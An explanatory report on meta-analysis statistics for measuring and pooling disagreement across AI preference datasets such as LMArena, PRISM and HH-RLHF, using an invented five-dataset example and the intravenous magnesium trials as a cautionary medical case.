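An interval for tau shows how uncertain its estimate is. Veroniki and colleagues recommend several ways to compute one, including the Q-profile method. The analyst picks a trial value of tau squared and recomputes Q and the pooled estimate with weights of 1/(standard error² + tau²). If the trial value is right, Q should follow the same distribution as when chance is the only source of variation, so with five datasets it should fall between 0.48 and 11.1 in 95% of cases. The 95% interval for tau squared contains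 every trial value that puts Q in this range, and the square roots of its endpoints give the interval for tau.

In the invented example, the interval for tau runs from about 0.17 to 0.83. If the average effect is zero, a typical dataset's win rate is 4 points away from an even split at the lower end of the interval and 20 points away at the upper end. Ten datasets with the same spread would narrow the interval to roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which is still wide. The calculation also assumes that the datasets' true effects are independent draws from a normal distribution. Independence is doubtful when several datasets share a recruitment platform or use the same language models.

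The three most common methods for estimating tau are DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel and restricted maximum likelihood (REML). DerSimonian-Laird, the formula above, is the default in much software. It weights datasets by 1/(standard error²), so the largest datasets dominate. Paule-Mandel uses weights of 1/(standard error² + tau²) and adjusts tau² until Q equals k − 1. REML finds the tau² that makes the observed spread most probable under a normal distribution, and corrects for having estimated the average from the same data.

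In the example, the three methods give 0.273, 0.285 and 0.284. These differences are trivial, but they can grow when one dataset is much larger than the rest. If dataset A had a hundred times as many comparisons and the same estimate, the DerSimonian-Laird figure would rise to 0.30, because the formula would then mostly measure how far the other datasets are from A. The Paule-Mandel figure would stay at 0.285. Public preference datasets differ greatly in size, which is a reason to prefer Paule-Mandel or REML.

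Recommendations in the medical literature are mostly consistent. Veroniki and colleagues reviewed 16 estimators and favoured Paule-Mandel in general and REML for continuous outcomes. Brini and Leung warn that DerSimonian-Laird tends to underestimate tau when there are fewer than ten studies or heterogeneity is substantial. *Individual participant data meta-analysis of intervention studies with time-to-event outcomes* attributes the underestimation to small samples, because the method treats their standard errors as exactly known. This is less of a concern for datasets with thousands of comparisons.

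Hönekopp and Linden ran 1,000 simulated meta-analyses in each of 1,440 conditions. When the studies were unbiased, REML did well and Paule-Mandel nearly as well. When the simulated researchers left out non-significant results or tried several analyses and reported the best one, Paule-Mandel did poorly, while DerSimonian-Laird and REML held up. But their smallest simulated meta-analysis had nine studies, more than most comparisons of preference datasets have. *Heterogeneity estimation in meta-analysis of standardized mean differences* reports that earlier simulations disagreed about the best estimator, possibly because their setups differed.

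REML is a reasonable default, with Paule-Mandel as a check. *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses* notes that REML's iterative algorithm sometimes fails to converge. When that happens, the Paule-Mandel estimate is used instead. Reporting the interval is more important than choosing between the methods, since in the example their estimates differ by 0.01 and the interval is 0.66 wide.

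An analysis of individual raters supports this. Movva and colleagues estimated tau across raters in Community Alignment for 31 features, using only raters with at least 200 annotations. REML and Paule-Mandel ranked the features by tau in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). When they split the raters into two random halves and used the same method on both, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.77, so the ranking depended more on which raters were sampled than on the choice of method.

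### Features on which real datasets disagree

The best evidence about whole datasets comes from Movva and colleagues' study, described earlier. It compares a dozen general features across LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Reddit, with a bootstrapped 95% interval for each effect.

The effects of several features changed sign between datasets. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, but the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of that tone. The effect of flippant jokes, mentioned earlier, also changed sign. Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's raters preferred responses without these features.

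Other preferences were consistent across the datasets. Raters favoured direct, on-topic answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, the win rate was 36 points higher for direct, on-topic responses and 48 points lower for responses in paragraphs instead of bullet points.

When an effect changes sign between datasets, Reddit and LMArena, whose labels come from visitors to public websites, tend to be on one side, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Tau doesn't reveal this grouping because it measures only how spread out the effects are. Two tight clusters can have the same tau as five evenly spaced datasets, but a plot of the individual estimates will show the difference.

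Movva and colleagues did not calculate tau across datasets, but some of their other figures show roughly how much datasets can disagree. Informal language raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. If the two win rates in each comparison add up to 100%, the log-odds for informality are about +0.14 on Reddit and −0.18 in PRISM, a gap of roughly 0.3. The invented example is therefore plausible, although its extremes are further apart. This estimate is rough because the two features came from separate autoencoders, one for each dataset, and are defined differently.

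By the same conversion, the datasets differ even more on formatting, even though both groups of raters like structure. Markdown formatting raised the win rate by 19 points on LMArena, a log-odds of 0.38, while the 48-point penalty for paragraphs in Community Alignment is equivalent to about 1.05 in favour of lists. The gap is nearly 0.7, more than twice the gap for informality. Again, the two features are not identical, but the example shows that a large tau doesn't have to mean that raters want opposite things.

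A developer needs to handle the two situations differently. If the effects are all positive, a reward model with the average weight pushes every group's responses in the right direction, but too far for some groups and not far enough for others. If the signs differ, any single non-zero weight pushes at least one group's responses in the wrong direction. The numbers of datasets with clearly positive and clearly negative effects are therefore worth reporting alongside tau.

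These results also cover only what the datasets have in common, because tau doesn't exist for a feature that can be measured in only one dataset. Movva and colleagues found that most preferences were specific to one dataset, such as the PRISM raters' preference for neutral discussions of religion.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Before anyone compared features in this way, researchers studied disagreement by training a reward model on one dataset and checking its accuracy on another. Such accuracies can't be pooled like effect estimates, but a very low one is still informative. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diverse Preferences for Large Language Model Alignment*, used Pythia-1.4B, a very small language model by current standards. They trained it separately on 17,106 comparisons from each of five datasets. Helpful and Harmless are two parts of HH-RLHF. OASST1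 contains conversations with an assistant, WebGPT answers to questions written with the help of web searches, and Summarize summaries of texts. The accuracies were:

| Trained on | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 66.8% | 35.9% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 53.3% |
| Harmless | 35.7% | 67.2% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| OASST1 | 59.1% | 43.3% | 66.6% | 66.3% | 55.8% |
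| WebGPT | 61.0% | 41.1% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 49.1% |
| Summarize | 60.1% | 42.6% | 58.7% | 60.4% | 58.4% |

An accuracy of 36% means that the model learned something useful for the other dataset but with the wrong sign, since a model that had learned nothing useful would score near 50%. With its predictions reversed, the Helpful model would get 64.1% of the Harmless comparisons right, only 3 points below the model trained on Harmless. The Harmless model with its predictions reversed would score 64.3% on Helpful, against 66.8% for the model trained on Helpful. Each test set has more than 2,300 comparisons, so the standard error is about 1 point and chance can't explain accuracies near 36%.

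The other datasets mostly agree with Helpful and with each other. The model trained on OASST1 was almost as accurate on WebGPT as the model trained on WebGPT itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training on any of these four datasets improves accuracy on the other three, but in their table the model trained on WebGPT did no better than chance on Summarize.

The loss from mixing datasets is an unreliable measure of how much they disagree, because it depends on the model and its training as well as on the raters. Simply mixing the five datasets gave 57.1% on Helpful and 52.6% on Harmless, 10 and 15 points below separate models, which is consistent with opposite preferences cancelling out. In a later version of the paper, the same base model trained on all five datasets together, with about 40,000 comparisons from each, reached 65.0% and 64.6%, while separate models reached 67.8% and 69.1%.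 The loss fell to 2.8 and 4.5 points, although the datasets were the same. One plausible reason is that the model learned to distinguish different kinds of prompt, so opposite preferences no longer had to share a weight. The later version also changed the learning rate, so one can't attribute the improvement to the extra data alone.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, ran a similar test on three kinds of mostly Chinese conversation: roleplay, chitchat and text creation. Models reached 54% to 58% accuracy when tested on the kind they were trained on, and 49.8% to 52.4% on a different kind. The tasks seem largely unrelated rather than opposed, but the evidence is weak because the models hardly learned their own task. Training on all three kinds together still lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on each, so a loss from mixing does not show that raters want opposite things.

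More recent cross-dataset tests look more harmonious. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives these accuracies for standard Bradley-Terry reward models:

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Skywork | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | 61.9% | 92.6% | 71.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% |

Every figure is above 50%, so no dataset is the reverse of another overall. However, an overall figure can hide a conflict between parts of a test set. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the Helpful model's 66.8% on Helpful and 35.9% on Harmless average about 51%. From that average alone, a reader would conclude that the model had learned nothing relevant, but it had learned something that helped on one half and hurt on the other. The 58.1% in the table could hide a milder conflict of this kind. Teams that use cross-dataset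 accuracy should split the test set by type of prompt.

Low accuracy can also have causes other than differences in taste. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit and UltraFeedback, then tested them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a separate reward model. Accuracy depended on how large a score difference each trained model had learned between good and bad responses, and on how well its training pairs covered the comparisons in the test. A dataset can therefore do badly because it contains few relevant comparisons, even if its raters would have agreed with the test labels.

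Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, used cross-training to define a single score, Alignment Dimension Conflict. They start with a reward model trained on a whole dataset and train a copy of it further on one part, such as the comparisons about helpfulness. They then measure how much accuracy the copy loses on each of the other parts, counting gains as zero, and average the squared losses over all parts. A team could do the same with whole datasets instead of parts.

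The score is useful for spotting training conflicts, but chance alone inflates it because it counts losses and not gains. When further training has no real effect and accuracies move only by chance, the score averages half the variance of those movements instead of zero. Q is also above zero on average under pure chance, but the formulas for I² and tau subtract its expected value.

Current reward models still fall well short of following every preference. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in controlled styles, and varied which preferences the models had to follow. The best model was right in 70% of pairwise comparisons. The benchmark measures how well a model adapts to different preferences, so it doesn't measure how much any two datasets disagree.

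## Choosing a pooled average: the magnesium trials

A team that wants a single weight for informality in its reward model needs one number from its five datasets, however much they differ. The common-effect average was +0.06, which would mean that raters like an informal tone on average. The random-effects average of the same five estimates is −0.04, which would mean that they dislike it. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different quantities.

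### What each average estimates

Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, separate three models that analysts often confuse, partly because two of them have nearly the same name:

| Model | Assumption about the true effects | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | They are identical | The one effect that all the datasets share |
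| Fixed-effects (plural) | Each dataset has its own, and they need not be related | The average effect in these datasets combined, weighted by how much information each one contributes |
| Random-effects | Each dataset's effect is a draw from a distribution | The mean of that distribution |

The common-effect and fixed-effects models both use the inverse-variance weighting described earlier, so both give +0.06 with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.09. Under the common-effect model, this number is the effect that all five datasets share, but the example has no such effect. Under the fixed-effects model, it is the average effect in a mixed population in which 41% resembles dataset A's population, 26% B's, 18% C's, 10% E's and 5% D's. That average exists whether or not the datasets agree. Rice and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to abandon inverse-variance weights whenever studies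 differ.

It is less clear why anyone would want to know about that particular mixture. Stevens (2026), in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches*, objects that the data determine the mixture, whereas a protocol should specify the population in advance. One example is a pair of trials of the drug methylphenidate in cancer patients. For the effect on fatigue, the fixed-effects average describes a population in which 43% of patients are like those in the first trial and 57% are like those in the second. For side effects, the proportions are 16% and 84%. A doctor who weighed the benefit against the side effects would be comparing results for two different populations.

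Preference data have the same problem, because a dataset's weight depends on how many of its pairs differ in the feature. For example, two datasets might have 10,000 pairs each. In the first, politeness differs in half of the pairs and jokes in 5%, and in the second these shares are reversed. The first dataset then gets 91% of the weight for politeness but only 9% for jokes. A reward model built from these averages would mostly reflect the first group of raters on politeness and the second group on jokes.

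Stevens accepts the fixed-effects average when the investigators choose the size of each group, as in a trial run at several hospitals. A company that commissions its own preference data could also choose its group sizes, so that each group's share of the informative comparisons matches its share of the users.

A team that only wants to know whether informality matters to any of its raters can divide each estimate by its standard error, square the results and add them up. This is a better test than the average, in which opposite effects cancel. The total would be about 5 if informality had no effect in any dataset, but in the example it is 355.

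### The random-effects average and its intervals

The random-effects model treats the five datasets as a sample from a larger collection that the team might have used. It adds the between-dataset variance to each dataset's own sampling variance:

weight = 1 / (standard error² + tau²)

The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau² is 0.074, while the largest squared standard error, dataset D's, is only 0.0036. Differences in precision therefore barely affect the weights, and every dataset gets 19% to 20%. Dataset A's weight falls from 41% to 20%, and D's rises from 5% to 19%. The weighted mean is −0.04, the same as the unweighted mean of the five estimates.

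The conventional standard error of this mean is one over the square root of the summed weights, or 0.123, which gives an interval from −0.28 to +0.20. Partlett and Riley (2016) point out in *Random effects meta-analysis* that this calculation assumes the between-study variance is known. Five datasets give only a rough estimate of that variance, so the interval is too narrow.

The Hartung-Knapp method calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the estimates instead:

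SE² = sum of weight × (estimate − mean)² / ((k − 1) × sum of weights)

It then multiplies the standard error by a value from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which for five datasets is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. In the example the standard error hardly changes, at 0.128, but the larger multiplier widens the interval, which now runs from −0.39 to +0.32. The average win rate of informal responses could be from 40% to 58%, so these datasets don't establish whether it is above or below 50%.

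Stevens simulated 160,000 meta-analyses for each of several conditions. With five studies and a tau² of 0.10, the conventional DerSimonian-Laird interval contained the true mean 87.6% of the time, an interval of the Hartung-Knapp type 93.9%, and the fixed-effects interval only 67.5%. Stevens notes that the fixed-effects interval aims at a different quantity, so its low coverage here is not a defect. But anyone who takes the interval from 0.04 to 0.09 as a statement about raters in general is confusing the two quantities.

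Better methods can't make up for a lack of datasets. Mathur warns that with 20 or fewer studies, even the best-performing standard methods can give very wide intervals.

A team that plans to serve a new group of people needs something else again, because the mean need not be the effect in any actual dataset. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, distinguish conclusions about the mean from conclusions about the whole distribution of effects, and suggest that random-effects analyses often leave out the key results. A prediction interval fills part of this gap. It gives a range for the true effect in a new, comparable dataset:

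mean ± t × √(tau² + SE²)

Here SE is the conventional standard error, and t usually has k − 2 degrees of freedom, which makes it 3.18. The resulting interval is −0.99 to +0.91, a win rate of 27% to 71%. It is wider than the range of the five estimates, −0.40 to +0.30, because both the mean and tau are uncertain. The five datasets therefore provide almost no guidance on whether a new group of raters would like an informal tone.

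The fixed-effects model has no equivalent interval. It makes no assumption about how the datasets are related, so it implies nothing about a dataset outside the analysis.

### Concatenating the data

A developer can also skip effect estimates and train on all the comparisons combined in one file. In the example, the file would contain about 24,500 pairs in which one response is more informal than the other. The informal response wins 51.5% of them, a log-odds of +0.06.

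This matches the fixed-effects average because, as Rice and colleagues explain, a regression on the combined data, adjusted for study, estimates the same quantity as fixed-effects pooling. A developer who concatenates datasets therefore weights them by size, perhaps without noticing. If dataset A had a hundred times as many comparisons and the same win rate, the concatenated data would give +0.29, practically A's own estimate, while the random-effects mean would still be −0.04.

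Medical statisticians have a further reason not to simply merge patients from different trials. Senn (2015), in *Is Pooling Fooling?*, stresses that analysts should pool the comparisons within each trial. Otherwise they partly compare treated patients in one trial with untreated patients in another, who may have been sicker to begin with. Preference data mostly avoid this problem, because each label already compares two responses from the same dataset. Analysts must still choose how to weight the datasets, and a famous medical case shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

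### How magnesium came to look effective

Intravenous magnesium is cheap, and researchers had reason to think it would help people who had just had a heart attack. In laboratory studies, it made dangerous heart rhythms less likely and protected heart muscle when the blood supply returned. Several small trials in the 1980s seemed to confirm that it helped patients.

Teo, Yusuf and colleagues (1991), in *Effects of intravenous magnesium in suspected acute myocardial infarction*, combined seven trials with 1,301 patients. Of the 657 who received magnesium, 25 died, compared with 53 of the 644 who did not. This was a 55% reduction in the odds of death, with a confidence interval from about one third to two thirds. They wrote that magnesium may reduce mortality, and called for large trials to confirm or refute the result.

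The next trial, LIMIT-2, was larger and also favourable. Among its roughly 2,300 patients, 90 died with magnesium and 118 without. In 1993, Yusuf, Teo and Woods added LIMIT-2 to the seven earlier trials and described magnesium as effective, safe, simple and inexpensive. According to *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995), they argued that doctors should start using it without further delay.

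The later ISIS-4 trial had 58,050 patients. In the magnesium group, 2,216 of 29,011 patients died (7.6%), compared with 2,103 of 29,039 (7.2%) in the control group. The statistical software metafor comes with a table of 16 of the trials, *dat.egger2001*, which shows how the pooled odds ratio changed. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with magnesium.

| Trials included | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
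|---|---|---|
| The first seven | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.71 |
| The first seven and LIMIT-2 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| All 15 other than ISIS-4 | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.68 |
| All 16 | 1.01 | 0.95 to 1.07 |

All four results come from a common-effect method. Inverse-variance weighting gives ISIS-4 about 93% of the total weight, so the last row is close to ISIS-4's own result.

Supporters of magnesium replied that ISIS-4 had given it too late. A further trial, MAGIC, tested this by treating 6,213 high-risk patients early. BioLINCC's *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*, a page in a US repository of trial data, describes the design as meant to maximise any benefit. Magnesium had no effect on deaths within 30 days.

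### One review with two answers

The Cochrane review *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) pooled early deaths from 22 trials with 72,476 patients. The common-effect method, which the review calls fixed-effect, gave an odds ratio of 0.99 (interval 0.94 to 1.04), which suggests that magnesium has no effect on early deaths. The random-effects method gave 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.82), which suggests that it cuts the odds of early death by about a third.

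The death counts in the review show where the difference comes from. In this table, the common-effect weights are the review's own, and the random-effects weights follow from its counts with DerSimonian and Laird's method:

| Trial | Patients | Deaths with magnesium | Deaths without | Odds ratio | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS-4 | 58,050 | 2,216 | 2,103 | 1.06 | 71.6% | 18% |
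| MAGIC | 6,213 | 475 | 472 | 1.00 | 14.8% | 17% |
| Zhu (2002) | 3,179 | 101 | 134 | 0.64 | 4.9% | 15% |
| LIMIT-2 | 2,300 | 90 | 118 | 0.74 | 4.0% | 14% |
| 18 smaller trials together | 2,734 | 54 | 131 | 0.41 | 4.7% | 35% |

Tau is about 0.26 on the log-odds scale, eight times ISIS-4's standard error of 0.03, so most of ISIS-4's precision makes no difference to its weight. The trial has 25 times as many patients as LIMIT-2 but only slightly more weight. The 18 small trials have fewer than 4% of the patients but more than a third of the weight, so a patient in one of them counts about 40 times as much as a patient in ISIS-4.

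The Hartung-Knapp method would not have prevented the problem. Applied to the same counts, it widens the interval only to 0.52–0.85, because it corrects the uncertainty of the average but keeps the same weights. A prediction interval would have been a better warning, since it runs from 0.37 to 1.19 and so allows that magnesium could do no good, or even some harm, in a new setting.

### Why the small trials and ISIS-4 disagreed

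The right average depends on why the trials differ. If magnesium works in some circumstances and ISIS-4 happened to test others, the small trials contain useful information, but the common-effect average gives them almost no weight. If the small trials are biased, the random-effects average still gives them a third of the weight.

Timing is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement between the trials, though it was the most popular one among magnesium's defenders. In animals, the benefit disappears if magnesium is given too long after blood flow returns, and patients in ISIS-4 received it later than those in LIMIT-2, after the first phase of clot-dissolving treatment. But the more than 23,000 ISIS-4 patients who reached hospital within six hours of their first symptoms had an odds ratio of 1.06, the same as those who arrived later. MAGIC also provides evidence against the timing explanation,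 though Li and colleagues note that the trials did not report exactly when magnesium was given relative to the return of blood flow.

Another possible explanation is that magnesium adds no benefit for patients who also receive clot-dissolving drugs. About 70% of ISIS-4's patients received them, compared with 35% in LIMIT-2. But among the ISIS-4 patients who did not, the odds ratio was 1.00.

Dose is harder to rule out as an explanation. The trials that gave less than 75 mmol in the first day had a pooled odds ratio of 0.59, and those that gave more had 1.04, with similar results within each group. However, ISIS-4 gave 80 mmol and LIMIT-2 gave 73, so the cutoff separates two very similar doses. Both large trials that showed no benefit also used high doses, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of dose from that of trial size. Li and colleagues find it implausible that a treatment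 would work at low doses but not at slightly higher ones, though they still list low doses as an open question.

Egger and Davey Smith favoured selective publication as the explanation, in which small trials with disappointing results never appear in print. They plotted each trial's effect against its size. Without such selection, small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the large ones, but the magnesium plot had a gap where small unfavourable trials should have been. They searched specialist journals and publications in other languages for the missing trials and found five more, but all five had results in magnesium's favour. This doesn't count against their explanation, since a search of published work can't find unpublished trials.

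They also found signs of careless analysis. One trial first reported significantly fewer cardiac deaths with magnesium, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analysed all patients in their assigned groups. One paper on that trial reported 16 deaths from other causes over nine months, but a later paper covering 22 months mentioned only eight.

Selective publication and weak small trials together are the most likely explanation. The results within ISIS-4 count against timing and clot-dissolving drugs as explanations. Dose remains possible but less plausible, because ISIS-4 tested only one. When Li and colleagues filtered the trials for quality and reanalyzed the nine that had properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get, the two methods still disagreed, at 1.02 and 0.74.

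Averages of small trials are not always misleading. Egger and Davey Smith contrast magnesium with streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug. The results of the small streptokinase trials were scattered evenly, and their average agreed with the later large trials.

In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, expert reviewers assessed the magnesium data as it accumulated. Their conclusions diverged more as the trials became more heterogeneous, and some reviewers became more sceptical over time and others less.

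### Separating the weights from the interval

An analyst can keep the inverse-variance weights and still allow for real differences between studies. Viechtbauer (2016), in *Alternative weighting schemes in the random-effects model to reduce the impact of publication bias*, gives the standard error for any set of fixed weights under the random-effects model:

SE² = sum of weight² × (standard error² + tau²) / (sum of weights)²

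If each trial is weighted by one over its squared standard error, the average is the same as in the common-effect model, but the interval also accounts for tau. In *Advances in the meta-analysis of heterogeneous clinical trials I*, Doi, Barendregt and colleagues propose a version of this called IVhet (inverse variance heterogeneity) and report that its intervals had the correct coverage in extensive simulations. Henmi and Copas's method also keeps the inverse-variance average, but uses a more complicated calculation for the interval that accounts for the uncertainty in tau.

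For the 22 magnesium trials, inverse-variance weights give an odds ratio of 0.99, with a random-effects interval from 0.67 to 1.47. The apparent benefit disappears, and the interval is much wider than the common-effect model's, which stayed within five percentage points of its estimate. For the five preference datasets, the same calculation gives +0.06, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.35.

Other cases show smaller shifts. Viechtbauer applies the methods to 23 trials of St John's wort for depression, where the outcome is how many times more likely patients were to improve than with a placebo:

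| Method | Response ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random-effects | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.12 |
| Inverse-variance weights, random-effects interval | 1.40 | 1.12 to 1.77 |
| Henmi-Copas | 1.40 | 1.09 to 1.80 |

The herb still appears to work, but less well. Similarly, in metafor's worked example *Henmi & Copas (2010)*, on acupuncture for nausea after surgery, the log odds ratio moves from −0.68 to −0.51, and the upper end of the interval rises from −0.29 to −0.03.

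Viechtbauer also makes a good argument for the standard random-effects weights. If the model is right, they give the most precise unbiased estimate of the mean. Under that model, ISIS-4 is a very precise measurement of one draw from the distribution of effects. A larger ISIS-4 would measure that draw more precisely but would not add another, so an analyst who wants the mean should spread the weight over many trials. In the magnesium data, replacing the random-effects weights with inverse-variance weights raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.20.

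The argument depends on a trial's size being unrelated to its effect, but in the magnesium trials the two are strongly related. The 18 small trials have a pooled odds ratio of 0.41, the two with 2,000 to 4,000 patients have odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.64, and the two largest have 1.00 and 1.06. When size and effect are related like this, random-effects weights move the average towards whatever is peculiar to small trials. Inverse-variance weights reduce that bias in the average but increase its variance. Using only the largest trial would reduce the bias most, but the result would then depend on a single study.

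### Weights for preference datasets

In the five-dataset example, each comparison in D counts nearly nine times as much as a comparison in A under random-effects weights. That is fine if D is a careful survey of people whom the other datasets missed. If D is the work of a few hurried annotators, their 1,100 comparisons have about as much influence on the mean as A's 10,000. Leaving out one dataset at a time shows which one the result depends on:

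| Datasets | Weighted by precision | Random-effects |
|---|---|---|
| All five | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Without A, the largest | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Without D, the smallest | +0.08 | +0.05 |

Removing A reverses the sign of the precision-weighted average, and removing D reverses the sign of the random-effects one.

The medical remedy doesn't fully suit preference datasets. Inverse-variance weights worked for the magnesium trials because the largest trial was also one of the most carefully run. Preference datasets are often large because their labels were cheap, as with Reddit votes or a language model's ratings. A much smaller dataset can be more useful, as the earlier comparison of PKU-SafeRLHF with HH-RLHF showed. Henmi and Copas's method would let the largest dataset dominate the average, however poor its labels.

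Computing both averages is still useful, because a large gap between them means the result depends on the weights. With more than a handful of datasets, the team can also check whether the small ones lean in one direction.

If the team knows who its users are, it can set the weights itself. Suppose 40% of a company's users resemble D's raters, 20% B's, 20% C's, 10% A's and 10% E's. The weighted average is then −0.17, with an interval from −0.22 to −0.12 that reflects only the finite number of labels. This is a fixed-effects average for a population the team chose in advance, which answers Stevens's objection. It relies on the user shares being right and on each dataset being a fair sample of its group, and a larger dataset doesn't make either more likely.

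## Finding out why the datasets disagree

A weighted average does not explain why raters like an informal tone in datasets A and E but dislike it in B, C and D, and what a developer should do depends on the reason. If the datasets disagree because their prompts differ, a reward model can learn which prompts suit an informal tone. If groups of raters want opposite things on the same prompts, the developer has to choose between the groups or serve each one separately.

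### Moderators and meta-regression

Meta-regression adds moderators to the random-effects model as predictors. With one moderator, the model is:

effect in dataset i = b0 + b1 × (moderator in dataset i) + uᵢ + eᵢ

The coefficient b1 is the change in the true effect when the moderator rises by one. The term uᵢ is the part of dataset i's true effect that the moderator does not explain, and its variance is the remaining tau². The term eᵢ is sampling error.

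Suppose datasets A and E came from visitors to public websites (coded 1) and the other three came from hired annotators (coded 0). The regression gives b0 = −0.22 and b1 = 0.48, so the informal response wins about 44% of the time with hired annotators and 56% with website visitors. The 95% interval for b1 runs from 0.11 to 0.85. Tau falls from 0.285 to 0.12, so the moderator accounts for about four fifths of the between-dataset variance.

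This result could easily be a coincidence. There are ten ways to pick two datasets out of five, so an irrelevant property that happens to be true of two datasets has a one in ten chance of picking out A and E. A team that tries seven such properties has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match. If the team puts four moderators into the regression at once, the model has five coefficients for five estimates and will normally fit them exactly, whatever the moderators are. A common rule of thumb in medicine is to have at least ten studies per moderator. By that standard, five datasets are too few for even one moderator.

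Moderators also often vary together. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, Reddit and LMArena often disagree with the other three datasets. Their labels came from website visitors who were unpaid and voted when they chose to. These properties all separate the five datasets in the same way, so no regression on the five estimates can determine which property matters.

Datasets may also disagree because they were collected at different times. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that Chatbot Arena's voters have raised their standards. The site is well suited to studying this because many of its models are fixed versions that the public has judged over many months. If standards do rise, two datasets collected a year apart could differ even if the same kind of person labeled both.

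### Patterns across datasets and patterns among raters

A pattern across datasets need not hold among the raters within them. In this invented example, two datasets have different shares of older raters:

| Dataset | Share of raters over 50 | Effect of informality, younger raters | Effect of informality, raters over 50 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20% | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| G | 60% | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.18 |

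In both datasets, older raters like informality more than younger ones do. But the dataset with more older raters has the lower average, so an analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that older people dislike informality. Statisticians call this mistake ecological bias. The averages differ for some other reason, perhaps because G's prompts are about work.

An analyst with every comparison can avoid it. Medical researchers often can't get the equivalent data, because the records of individual patients are usually confidential. Public preference datasets normally contain every comparison, which is a real advantage over medicine. The analyst can then estimate two coefficients for age:

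effect for a rater in dataset i = b0 + between × (share over 50 in dataset i) + within × (rater's age group − share over 50 in dataset i) + uᵢ

Age group is 1 for raters over 50 and 0 for everyone else. In the example, the within-dataset coefficient is +0.20 and the between-dataset coefficient is −1.05. If the analyst enters age group without subtracting each dataset's share of raters over 50, the model estimates a single coefficient that blends the two. The analyst can also avoid this blending by estimating the difference between age groups separately in each dataset and then pooling those differences like any other effect estimates.

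The within coefficient is also much more precise than the between coefficient, whose precision depends mainly on the number of datasets. If 10,000 pairs differ in informality and each age group labelled half of them, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.04, or somewhat more once the analyst accounts for repeated labels from the same people.

Movva and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the Community Alignment dataset. For each feature, they compared a regression with one effect for all raters to one that let the effect vary with the rater's country, age, gender, education or politics. How much raters liked cultural or spiritual reflections varied with their politics, and how much they preferred paragraphs to lists varied with their age, gender and education. Differences between datasets can't have produced these results, since all the raters belong to one dataset.

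These tests still don't prove that age or politics is the cause. In many datasets people write their own prompts, and different groups write about different things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found that older participants talked more about elections and travel, and that participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Differences between age groups in PRISM could therefore be partly due to topic. The tests also need information about the raters, which HH-RLHF does not provide.

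### Exchanging the raters, the prompts and the responses

An experiment can separate causes that a regression can't. The team takes a sample of pairs from each of two datasets and asks both groups of raters to label both samples. For datasets A and D, the effects of informality might be:

| | A's raters | D's raters |
|---|---|---|
| A's pairs | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| D's pairs | −0.25 | −0.40 |

The original datasets are the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 0.70. Changing only the raters lowers the effect by 0.10 or 0.15, while changing only the pairs lowers it by 0.55 or 0.60. In this example, most of the disagreement comes from the pairs, and only about a fifth comes from the raters.

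To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses, the team also generates new responses to A's prompts by D's method, and to D's prompts by A's method. That makes four sets of pairs and, with two groups of raters, eight cells. All raters should use the same interface and instructions, or differences in these will look like differences between the raters.

The original raters should also label the same pairs again, because people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had originally found it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had found it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but these results suggest that a new group could agree with the old labels only 70% of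 the time and still have the same taste as the original raters.

Researchers have carried out several parts of this design. The simplest part is to keep the pairs and change the raters. Three studies of public voting websites, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), *BigCodeArena* (2025) and *VisionArena* (2024), asked experts to relabel a sample of visitors' votes:

| Study | Comparisons | Experts' agreement with visitors | Experts' agreement with each other |
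|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | 160 | 72% to 83% | 79% and 90% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 470 | 80% and 86% | 83% |
| *VisionArena* (without ties) | 100 | 72% | 77% |

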